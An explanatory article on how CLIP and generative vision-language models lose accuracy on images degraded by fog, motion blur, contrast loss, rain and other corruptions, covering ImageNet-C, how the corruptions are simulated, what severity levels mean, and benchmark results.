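# How image-and-text classifiers lose accuracy under fog, rain, contrast loss, motion blur and other common image corruptions

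## Image-and-text classifiers and the corruption test

An image-and-text classifier is a model that categorizes photographs by relating them to words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, compares a photograph with a set of written class names and picks the best match. Newer systems, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, take a photograph and a question and write an answer. Everyday photographs are often poor because fog hides the subject or the camera moves during the exposure. Researchers call this kind of damage, which occurs without an attacker, a common corruption. To measure its effect on accuracy, they count a classifier's correct answers on labeled images, then degrade the images by algorithm at increasing strengths and count again.

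In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that processes a picture as a grid of patches 16 pixels wide. The model named the right class for 67.7% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 classes of object. Its average accuracy fell to 24.51% across fifteen corruptions at the highest of five strengths. Accuracy was 35.88% under heavy fog, 24.50% under motion blur and 17.20% under severe contrast loss. Each figure is based on 5,000 images, so the sampling error is about one point either way, far smaller than these drops. Random guessing would score 0.1%, so the model can still use some information in even the worst of these images.

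### Contrastive models and zero-shot classification

CLIP is a contrastive model that scores how well an image matches each of a set of texts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a text into another list of the same length. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pushed the embeddings of each true pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

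That procedure does not refer to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CLIP used none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs. CLIP can still classify ImageNet pictures by matching them to written class names, with no training on the labelled task. This is called zero-shot classification.

The first step is to put every class name into a sentence, usually "a photo of a" followed by the name. This helps because web captions are seldom a single word, and single words can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy from the sentence alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different sentences.

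The text encoder then computes an embedding $z_c$ for each class $c$. It has to do this only once, since the same 1,000 embeddings serve for every photograph. The image encoder computes an embedding $v$ for the photograph, and the model compares $v$ with each $z_c$ by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{sim}(v,z)=\frac{v\cdot z}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

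A softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v,z_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(v,z_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how far apart the probabilities are. Training determines $\tau$, but Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

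Suppose there are three classes, the photograph shows a lighthouse, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Class | Similarity, clean | Probability, clean | Similarity, in fog | Probability, in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 0.27 | 84.4% | 0.23 | 24.5% |
| Water tower | 0.25 | 11.4% | 0.24 | 66.5% |
| Obelisk | 0.24 | 4.2% | 0.22 | 9.0% |

Dividing by 0.01 turns the clean similarities into 27, 25 and 24, and because the softmax is exponential, a lead of 0.02 in similarity becomes a probability ratio of more than seven to one. In fog all three similarities fall, but the one for the lighthouse falls furthest, so the classifier's answer changes to the water tower. If all three had fallen by 0.04, the probabilities would not have changed. A corruption therefore does harm when it lowers the image's similarity to the correct class more than its similarity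 to some wrong class, and with 1,000 classes there is often a wrong class close by.

### Generative models and how their answers become a score

A generative vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) traces the development from CLIP through models such as BLIP-2, which connect a pretrained image encoder to a large language model, to LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which can hold a conversation about an image. Because generative VLMs answer in sentences, measuring their accuracy requires a way to mark each answer right or wrong.

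With multiple-choice questions this is fairly simple. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write $M(I,Q)$ for the reply of model $M$ to image $I$ and question $Q$. An answer extractor $g$ reduces the reply to one of the options, so that a sentence ending in "the answer is B" becomes B. For $N$ questions with correct answers $y_i$, the accuracy under corruption $A$ at severity $s$ is

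$$\mathrm{Acc}_{A,s}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(M(A(I_i,s),Q_i))=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the same sum with the original image $I_i$ in place of the corrupted one. Questions, options and wording stay fixed, so any change in the score comes from the image.

A second way to score the same questions uses the model's internal score for each option. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, apply a softmax to these scores and count the highest as the answer. This makes a generative model behave rather like CLIP with four class names. It also shows when the right option loses probability to the others but still ranks first, which an extractor cannot detect. Sui and colleagues warn that these probabilities are suitable for comparing one model's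 results on clean and corrupted images, but not for comparing model families.

Scoring is harder when a model names an object outright, and the choice of method matters a great deal. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three tasks on clean ImageNet photographs. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks from four class names. In the closed-world task, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and the model must return one. In the open-world task, the model names what is in the picture without a list, and a text encoder finds the ImageNet class whose name is closest to the reply.

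GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified 99.6% of 625 images correctly when choosing between the right class and three random ones. On the same images, its accuracy was 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes. Fog that lowers a model's accuracy by many points in the 1,000-class task might therefore barely lower it against random options, since a vague outline is enough to tell a lighthouse from a guinea pig.

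Another problem with the closed-world task is that models sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8% of images. Its accuracy was 43.4% when every off-list reply was counted as wrong and 52.7% when those replies were mapped to the nearest listed class, compared with 62.0% on the open-world task. Kisel and colleagues also found that off-list replies were more frequent on images that contain no ImageNet object, where LLaVA-OneVision's rate reached 42.5%. If blur and fog have a similar effect, part of the measured accuracy loss under corruption would come from off-list replies. A strict prompt also leaves the model no room to decline. The instructions in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) include "If uncertain, guess the most likely class", so the model still gives a confident-looking label to an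 illegible picture.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the test set from which most of these tests derive. Earlier studies had each chosen their own few distortions, which made results hard to compare and easy to cherry-pick. ImageNet-C applies a fixed set of fifteen corruptions from four families, each at five severity levels, to the ImageNet validation images, giving 75 test conditions.

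| Family | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption for development |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The grouping is partly a matter of convention. Brightness is classed as weather because daylight varies, while contrast, which also depends on the light, is classed as a digital corruption. The fifteen corruptions do not include rain, though several later suites do. The closest equivalent is spatter, an extra corruption that imitates rain or mud on the lens. All the corruptions are algorithms applied to finished photographs, and where possible they vary at random, so the fog pattern differs from image to image. The files are lightly compressed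 JPEGs, so images with added noise also have slight compression damage.

ImageNet-C also inherits ImageNet's label errors. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 validation images, the original label was missing from the corrected set of labels for 9.6% of them, and another 4.3% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A good model is marked wrong on a mislabelled image whether the image is clean or foggy. Label errors therefore lower clean accuracy and probably make the measured loss from corruption slightly too small.

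*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, states that networks should not be trained on any of the test's 75 corruptions. The 2019 paper discourages such training and asks researchers to declare it if they do it anyway. Training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed, as are ordinary cropping and mirroring. The aim is to measure how a model copes with corruptions it has not seen before, as people cope with a new photo filter. Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur does not teach it to handle other types, so a high score gained by training on the test corruptions would be weak evidence that a model can handle others. Developers can use the four extra corruptions for tuning.

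Hendrycks and Dietterich published the first results, for networks that are now outdated. They compared AlexNet, from 2012, with successors up to ResNet-50, from 2015, all trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. Error on corrupted images fell too. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on the paper's summary measure, mean corruption error, which sets AlexNet at 100. A second measure, which also sets AlexNet at 100, counts only the error that corruption adds to a network's clean error, and ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on it. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it did better on all images, but corruption added slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself "has barely changed".

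That conclusion covers one line of networks over about three years, although it became well known and is sometimes repeated as if it held for deep learning in general. The same paper, which predates CLIP, contained exceptions. ResNeXt-50, with a clean error of 22.9%, scored 88.6 on the second measure, and the larger ResNeXt-101 scored 80.1.

### Distribution shift and adversarial attack

A corruption test measures how well a classifier handles one kind of distribution shift. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is given later. Statisticians call the source of a set of images a distribution. The later images may come from another country or another kind of camera, they may be drawings where the training images were photographs, or they may be the same photographs with fog added.

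Radford and colleagues follow an earlier study by Taori and others in separating natural shifts, which use newly collected images, from synthetic ones, which are made by altering existing images. ImageNet-C is synthetic. Taori's group found that techniques that raise scores on synthetic shifts often bring no consistent gain on natural ones. The widely quoted result that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift comes from seven natural test sets, which include sketches and video frames. None of the seven applies artificial fog or blur, so the result is compatible with the steep losses in *BATCLIP*.

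Common corruptions also differ from adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a small change to an image for the purpose of fooling a given model. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x,y)$ an image and its label from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $C$ a set of corruptions $c$ with the frequencies at which they occur in the world. Corruption robustness is

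$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

This is the chance of a correct answer on a corrupted image, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

where $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels and $b$ a small limit on its size. The first formula has an average where the second has a minimum: the attacker searches through all the permitted changes for the most damaging one. (Read literally, the second formula looks for one $\delta$ that works on every image. Attackers usually compute a fresh one for each picture, which is worse still for the classifier.)

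A model's average accuracy under common corruptions cannot substitute for its worst-case accuracy under attack, or vice versa. An attacker's change must stay small, often too small for a person to notice, whereas heavy fog alters nearly every pixel a great deal, so a model that withstands every small change may still fail in fog. CLIP's lowest score among the fifteen corruptions in *BATCLIP* was 11.18%, for Gaussian noise, but this is not an adversarial worst case because the noise is random and does not depend on the model. The average also depends on how often each corruption occurs. Nobody knows those frequencies for the world at large, and the usual ImageNet-C average gives all fifteen corruptions equal weight.

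### From naming objects to answering questions

Since about 2025, researchers have applied the ImageNet-C method to generative models, mostly by degrading the pictures in existing question sets. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes this work as a continuation of the common-corruption tradition, separate from research on attacks. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) shows captions that versions of LLaVA wrote for pictures degraded with snow, noise and blur. *CLEAR* (2026) used 16 corruptions at three levels, making 48 degraded copies of each image, and kept each benchmark's original scoring. One of its sources, MMBench, has 2,974 multiple-choice questions on perception and reasoning. Saxena and colleagues used 49 types of alteration, including flips and watermarks. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) used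 20 types in tests of visual reasoning, counting complete removal of the image as one.

These tests are similar, but they differ in ways that affect how to read their results. Saxena and colleagues kept many of ImageNet-C's corruption types but set their own strengths, labelled low, mid and high, so "high" fog in their suite need not match level 5 in ImageNet-C. Sui and colleagues began with 4,000 questions and kept 849, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the image got worse. This makes the resulting set, Bench-C, sensitive to differences between models, but a model that loses ten points on it would probably lose less on the full 4,000 questions.

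## How fog, rain, contrast loss and motion blur are simulated

Whether "high" fog in one suite matches level 5 fog in another depends on what each algorithm does to the pixels. In both cases a corruption is a function of an image, a severity and a random draw:

$$x'=c(x,s,\omega)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $s$ is the severity level and $\omega$ is the random part, such as the direction of a blur or the shape of a cloud. Saxena and colleagues compute a random seed from each image's position in the test set, so every model gets the same cloud on the same picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide the corrupted ImageNet-C images for download, which also lets every model be tested on the same images. Rerunning the code with another seed produces different clouds. These differences should average out over thousands of images, but they can change a model's prediction on a single image.

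The machine-learning library yamle includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. For images more than 64 pixels wide, it uses these constants:

| Corruption | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast loss | Factor $k$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Motion blur | Kernel length (pixels) | 21 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| Motion blur | Spread $\sigma$ (pixels) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
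| Fog | Strength $a$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog | Roughness decay | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

### Contrast loss

Contrast loss pulls every pixel towards the average of the image. The code computes the mean $m$ of each color channel over the whole picture, then keeps only a fraction $k$ of each pixel's distance from that mean:

$$x'=m+k(x-m)$$

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a mean of 120, four pixels change like this:

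| Original value | Level 1 ($k=0.4$) | Level 5 ($k=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 115 |
| 110 | 116 | 119.5 |
| 130 | 124 | 120.5 |
| 240 | 168 | 126 |

The darkest and brightest of these pixels start 220 steps apart, but end up only 88 steps apart at level 1 and 11 at level 5. Because each color channel has its own mean, a photograph of a lawn fades to dull green rather than gray.

Rounding causes the loss of information; without it, anyone who knew $m$ and $k$ could reverse the formula. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so at level 5 about twenty neighboring brightness values round to the same number, and each channel keeps about 13 distinct values out of 256.

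### Motion blur

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels on a short line through it. The set of weights is called the kernel. For a pixel at position $p$ and a line in direction $u$,

$$x'(p)=\sum_{j=-r}^{r}w_j\,x(p+ju),\qquad w_j\propto e^{-j^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The kernel covers $2r+1$ pixels, and its weights add up to one. The code picks the angle of the line at random between −45 and 45 degrees for each image. The weights follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, so pixels near the center count most. (A camera moving at a steady speed would weight every point on its path equally, so the bell curve is a simplification.)

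Levels 2, 3 and 4 use a kernel 31 pixels long and differ only in $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ gives more weight to the far ends of the kernel, which blurs the image more. If a bright wire one pixel wide lies at right angles to the blur on a black background, its peak brightness falls to 13% of the original at level 1 and 3% at level 5. A long wire parallel to the blur keeps nearly all of its brightness, because each wire pixel is averaged mostly with other wire pixels. The amount of detail lost therefore depends on the direction of an object's identifying features relative to the blur.

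### Fog

The fog function adds a random cloud texture to the picture, which it makes with the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm starts with values only at the corners of a square grid. It sets the center to the average of the four corners plus a random amount, then the midpoint of each side to the average of its four nearest neighbors plus another random amount. This produces four smaller squares, and the algorithm repeats these steps on each until every pixel has a value.

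The random amounts shrink from round to round, so the early rounds make broad banks of fog and the late ones make fine wisps. After each round, the code divides the amounts by the square of the roughness decay in the table. That square is 4 at level 1 and about 2 at level 5. On a grid 256 pixels wide, the last round's random amounts are about 1/16,000 of the first round's at level 1, and about 1/110 at level 5. Level 5 fog is therefore much more finely mottled, as well as thicker.

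The code then rescales the texture to values $P$ between 0 and 1 and mixes it in. With pixel values also between 0 and 1, and $M$ as the brightest value in the picture,

$$x'=(x+aP)\,\frac{M}{M+a}$$

Most photographs contain some nearly white pixel, so $M$ is usually close to 1. When $M$ is 1, the formula reduces to $0.4x+0.6P$ at level 1 and $0.25x+0.75P$ at level 5. Where $P$ is 0.5, pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.38 and 0.62 at level 1, and 0.425 and 0.575 at level 5.

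Fog and contrast loss both remove 60% of the scene's contrast at level 1. At level 5, fog removes 75% and contrast loss removes 95%. This may partly explain why CLIP's accuracy in *BATCLIP* was about twice as high under level 5 fog as under level 5 contrast loss, even though fog also adds a distracting pattern.

### Distance and the physics of haze

In real haze, distant objects fade more than near ones. The standard optical model is

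$$I=Jt+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

where $J$ is the clear scene, $I$ the hazy image and $A$ the light that the haze itself scatters into the camera. The transmission $t$ is the share of an object's own light that reaches the camera. It falls with the object's distance $d$, at a rate $\beta$ that depends on how thick the haze is. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per meter, a bicycle 10 meters away keeps 74% of its contrast, a house at 50 meters keeps 22%, and a tree at 100 meters keeps 5%.

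The ImageNet-C formula has the same form. Writing $t$ for $M/(M+a)$ turns it into

$$x'=xt+MP(1-t)$$

In evenly spread haze, $t$ varies with distance and $A$ is constant. In ImageNet-C, $t$ is the same for every pixel, and the scattered light $MP$ varies at random. The result looks like a flat photograph behind a patchy veil, without the depth cue that helps separate a near object from its background in real haze. Because ImageNet's subjects are often close to the camera, the simulated fog probably obscures the subject more and the background less than real haze of the same average thickness would. Whether that makes the test harder overall depends on how much a classifier relies on the background.

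*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) added the missing depth information. Most of its 20 corruptions require the distance to each pixel. Its fog follows the optical model directly. For motion blur, the software uses the distances to turn the photograph into points in space, then moves a virtual camera along a path and renders the view from each position. It fills in the gaps that open up behind near objects and combines the views. Near objects therefore blur more than distant ones, as they do in a real photograph taken from a moving car, whereas the ImageNet-C kernel blurs both equally.

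ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with MiDaS, a model that predicts depth from a single picture. To check these estimates, they corrupted 1,280 images from a data set with known depth, once with the true distances and once with the predicted ones. They then ran both versions through a model that estimates which way surfaces face. Its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, so predicted depth is a usable but inexact substitute.

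They also tested classifiers trained for robustness on ImageNet images with flat and depth-aware corruptions. The general trends were similar, but the ANT training method beat the AugMix method on the flat corruptions and only matched it on the depth-aware ones. Some of ANT's advantage therefore seems specific to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

### Rain

Neither ImageNet-C nor the suite by Kar and colleagues includes rain, and the suites that do include it simulate it in different ways. The simplest methods draw streaks over the finished image.

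The image-processing library imgaug makes rain from one to three layers. For each layer, it scatters specks over a coarse grid, where each point has a 3% to 14% chance of getting one, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. It then smears the specks into streaks at an angle of up to 15 degrees from vertical. The smear is 4% to 20% as long as the image, or 8 to 40 pixels for an image 200 pixels across. Finally, it blends gray into the image wherever there is a streak.

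Albumentations, another such library, draws streaks with a set slant, length, width and color. It then blurs the picture and multiplies its brightness by 0.7, because rainy scenes tend to be blurry and dark. This degrades the whole image, whereas rain from imgaug only covers parts of it. If a model loses accuracy on Albumentations rain, the streaks, the blur or the darkening may be the cause, and a single accuracy score for "rain" cannot separate their effects.

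Rain streak settings also vary widely. *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models* (2025), a study of software that removes rain from pictures, draws 200 to 300 streaks per image. In the narrowest setting, every streak is 5 pixels wide and about 30 long, at an angle within 5 degrees of the central direction. In the widest, streaks are 1 to 9 pixels wide and 5 to 60 long, at angles up to 70 degrees either way. The study trains models on rain from one generator and tests them on rain from another. The two kinds look similar to people, but the models still have considerable trouble with the change.

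Real rain also wets the ground and lands on the lens. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about video, approximates reflections on wet roads and treats droplets on the lens as a corruption of its own. It also computes rain in linear light, meaning on numbers proportional to the physical amount of light. The numbers in an ordinary image file are not proportional to light: a stored value of 128 stands for roughly a fifth of the light of 255, not half. Light from raindrops and light from the scene add up physically, so blending the stored values, as imgaug does, gets the brightness of the mixture wrong. (The ImageNet-C fog function works on stored values as well.)

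*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) goes further by generating wet surfaces as well as rain, at several intensities, from information about the scene. It tests models that label regions or find objects in street scenes. Simulating wet surfaces matters most when the road takes up much of the picture, and would matter less for a close-up of an object.

### Four meanings of severity

In the code, severity is just a column number in a table of settings, and the steps between columns are uneven. Going from level 4 to level 5 halves the scene's remaining contrast under contrast loss, but reduces it by only an eighth under fog. From level 3 to level 4, the fog's texture changes but its strength stays the same.

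Severity can also mean the measured change in the pixels. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images window by window and gives 1 for identical ones. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu\mu'}{\mu^2+\mu'^2}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,x')}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean brightness of the window before and after, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_{x'}$ measure its contrast, and the covariance measures how far the two patterns agree. For contrast loss, in a window whose mean equals that of the whole image, this simplifies to $2k/(1+k^2)$. The result is 0.69 at level 1 and 0.10 at level 5. A value of 0.10 suggests that hardly anything of the picture is left, yet every edge is still in its place, only very faint.

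How bad an image looks to people is not a reliable guide to how hard it is for a model. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied controlled degradations and style changes to the images in several question sets, and found that a model's answers sometimes improve when an image departs from what people regard as good quality.

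The meaning closest to a classifier's task is how much information about the class is gone. If $Y$ is the correct label, this is the drop in mutual information, a measure of how much an image reduces one's uncertainty about the label. As long as the random draw $\omega$ does not depend on the label,

$$I(Y;X')\le I(Y;X)$$

so a corruption can never add class information. It can leave nearly all of it in place, however, while making the image look dreadful. Contrast loss before rounding is the extreme case, with a loss of exactly zero. An image that looks blank to a person may still contain an outline that a program could stretch back into view.

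Nobody can compute this quantity directly for photographs, because that would take a perfect observer. People can provide a lower limit, because if they can name the object, the image still contains enough information to identify it. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026), which includes rain among its 18 image corruptions, reports that human annotators averaged roughly 80% on questions whose image and wording were both corrupted. Most of the questions were therefore still answerable, but some of a model's accuracy loss on such a test may come from questions that nobody could answer.

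Level 3 fog and level 3 motion blur are not equal amounts in any of these senses. Each is only the middle setting of its own series. Level 3 fog keeps 29% of the scene's contrast at every point and adds a random pattern. Level 3 blur barely changes large even areas but removes fine detail that runs across the direction of the smear. The difference between a model's accuracy under level 3 fog and under level 3 blur therefore depends as much on the choice of constants as on the model. Comparing two models under the same fog avoids this problem.

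### How designers choose the levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich say their severities range from "negligible to pulverizing", which describes the outcome but doesn't give a rule for setting constants. Other designers have used more explicit rules, each based on a different meaning of severity.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* presents 40 corruptions, each at five levels. If a setting has a fixed range, the designers divide that range into five. If the range is open, they set the top level at the strongest value at which people can still recognize the image, then divide up the rest. The top levels of the open-ended corruptions therefore share a standard based on human recognition, but the lower levels are still set only by dividing a parameter's range.

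Kar and colleagues matched their corruptions to ImageNet-C's by how much they changed the pixels, measured by average SSIM over all images. When a corruption had a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, as motion blur did, they adjusted each level of their version until its average SSIM equalled that of the same ImageNet-C level. ImageNet-C's flat motion blur and their depth-aware version therefore have the same average SSIM at level 3, though one may hide the subject more than the other. Corruptions without a counterpart only had to fall in a similar SSIM range.

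Saxena and colleagues chose their low, mid and high settings by eye, and the constants are not consistently milder or harsher than ImageNet-C's. Their contrast factors are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If the factor works the same way, "mid" equals ImageNet-C's level 2 and "high" equals level 4. Their motion blur kernels are 5, 9 and 15 pixels long, all shorter than ImageNet-C's 21-pixel kernel at level 1. Kernel length exaggerates the difference, though. If all 15 pixels in the longest kernel have equal weight, their spread is about 4.3 pixels, which is between the spreads at levels 1 and 2. The fog opacities are listed as 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A layer with a literal opacity of 1.0 would hide the picture, so the number presumably scales a thinner layer. The constants alone are not enough to compare this fog with ImageNet-C's.

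### Image size, cropping and file format

The same constants can also produce different tests, depending on whether the image is corrupted before or after it is resized. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package of the original corruptions, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the corruption comes after resizing and cropping. At that size, the level 5 blur kernel spans 18% of the image's width. The same kernel would span 4% of the width, or about 9 pixels of the final image, if it were applied to an original 1,000 pixels wide that was then shrunk to 224. Contrast loss is nearly the same whether it is applied before or after shrinking, because shrinking an image barely changes its mean pixel value, though cropping can change it.

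Many generative models accept larger images than CLIP does, and applying the usual blur constants to them makes the test milder at the same severity level. Using the prepared 224-pixel files avoids this, but the clean images then need to be the same size, or part of the measured accuracy loss will come from low resolution.

Versions of the code for small images use different constants. For images up to 32 pixels wide, yamle sets the level 5 fog strength to 1.5, the same as level 1 on full-size images. It sets the level 5 contrast factor to 0.15, which is between levels 3 and 4 on full-size images. Rain settings also depend on image size. The imgaug documentation warns that its default drops tend to look like snowflakes on small images, and recommends larger drops for large images.

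Rewritten code introduces further differences. The package imagecorruptions, which extends the ImageNet-C functions to images of any shape, uses its own motion blur to avoid depending on an outside graphics library. yamle also uses its own motion blur, but its code puts the weights of a kernel named "horizontal" in a vertical column. Because the random rotation is at most 45 degrees, the blur always runs closer to vertical than to horizontal. yamle's fog function works only on images whose side is a power of two, which excludes the standard 224. Two papers that both report "motion blur, level 3" may therefore have used visibly different pictures, and readers can tell only if the papers name the package and version.

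The light JPEG compression used to save the ImageNet-C files also alters the images, especially those with little signal left. JPEG describes each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the weakest ones to zero. Level 5 contrast loss makes almost all of the patterns weak, so compression may erase outlines that the contrast function had preserved. A researcher who corrupts images in memory and passes them straight to the model skips the compression, so the model may score somewhat higher at the same nominal level.

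## How accuracy changes as severity rises

Corruption tests assume that accuracy falls as severity rises. For contrast loss, an ideal observer must do at least as well at level 1 as at level 2, because it can turn the level 1 image into the level 2 image by cutting the contrast by another quarter (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). This argument doesn't apply to fog, because the cloud texture changes from level to level. It also doesn't apply to real classifiers, which may do better on an image that contains less information but looks more like their training images. Accuracy therefore has to be measured at each level to show whether it falls at every step.

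### CLIP at five levels

Maharana and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy at all five severity levels with four image encoders: the convolutional network ResNet-101 and the vision transformers ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest. They used ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The two CIFAR datasets apply the same fifteen corruptions as ImageNet-C to images 32 pixels wide, from 10 and 100 classes respectively.

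Accuracy dropped as severity increased, whichever encoder they used, and most corruptions already caused a noticeable loss at level 1. The paper plots levels 1 to 4 without printing the numbers. At level 5, ViT-B/16 had these accuracies, in percent:

| Test set | Clean | Fog | Contrast loss | Motion blur | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 90.1 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
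| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6 | 41.6 | 34.6 | 43.2 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 67.7 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Fog lowers accuracy by 20 points on CIFAR-10-C and 32 on ImageNet-C. Part of this difference may arise because the usual code makes level 5 fog weaker for small images. The datasets also differ in number of classes and image detail, so the table doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

Stronger encoders are more accurate on clean images but still lose much of that accuracy under severe corruption. ViT-L/14 averaged 39.6% on ImageNet-C at severity level 5, compared with 24.5% for ViT-B/16 and 23.2% for ViT-B/32. SigLIP, a later contrastive model, fell from 82.0% on clean ImageNet images to 35.4% on the corrupted ones, a loss of about 47 points, slightly more than the 43 points ViT-B/16 lost.

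### Generative models at three levels

Saxena and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on generative models. Their main comparison covers nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters: three Qwen3-VL models, three InternVL3.5 models, two Molmo2 models and Gemma 3 12B. They report separate results for two Qwen models that reason at length before answering.

Of the 49 alterations, 42 come in low, mid and high versions. The other seven, which include mirroring, color inversion and conversion to gray, are either on or off. Each model answered the questions under all 133 resulting conditions, as well as with clean images and with no images. The questions are a 20% sample of two existing sets, drawn to preserve the mix of categories. MMBench, which depends heavily on seeing the picture, contributed 869 questions. MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from 30 academic subjects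 with ten options each, contributed 532. The prompt asked for only the letter of the answer.

On average, accuracy fell as severity rose. The mean loss on MMBench was 0.7 points at low severity, 1.9 at mid and about 4.5 at high. On MMMU-Pro, the corresponding losses were 0.4, 0.9 and about 1.6 points.

The generative models lost one point or less on MMBench in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a low-severity corruption, whereas CLIP lost accuracy noticeably at level 1 under most corruptions. The two results are compatible because the generative models faced milder contrast loss and motion blur at the lowest level and had far fewer answers to choose from.

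### The shapes of the curves

The averages hide several different patterns. These are the mean losses of the three InternVL3.5 models on MMBench, in percentage points:

| Corruption | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Zoom blur | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
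| Solarization | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

Accuracy falls steadily as motion blur and zoom blur become more severe. Pixelation has little effect until the highest severity level, where accuracy collapses. JPEG compression hardly affects accuracy at any of the three levels.

The shape of a severity curve depends partly on how the designers spaced the levels. Plotting the loss against the physical setting avoids this. The motion blur kernels are 5, 9 and 15 pixels long, and the loss grows almost linearly with length, by about 0.6 points per extra pixel over the first step and 0.7 over the second. For pixelation, the scale settings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to blocks about 1.1, 2 and 5 pixels wide. The loss per extra pixel of block width is three times as large over the second step as over the first, so the spacing alone doesn't explain the sharp drop at the last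 level.

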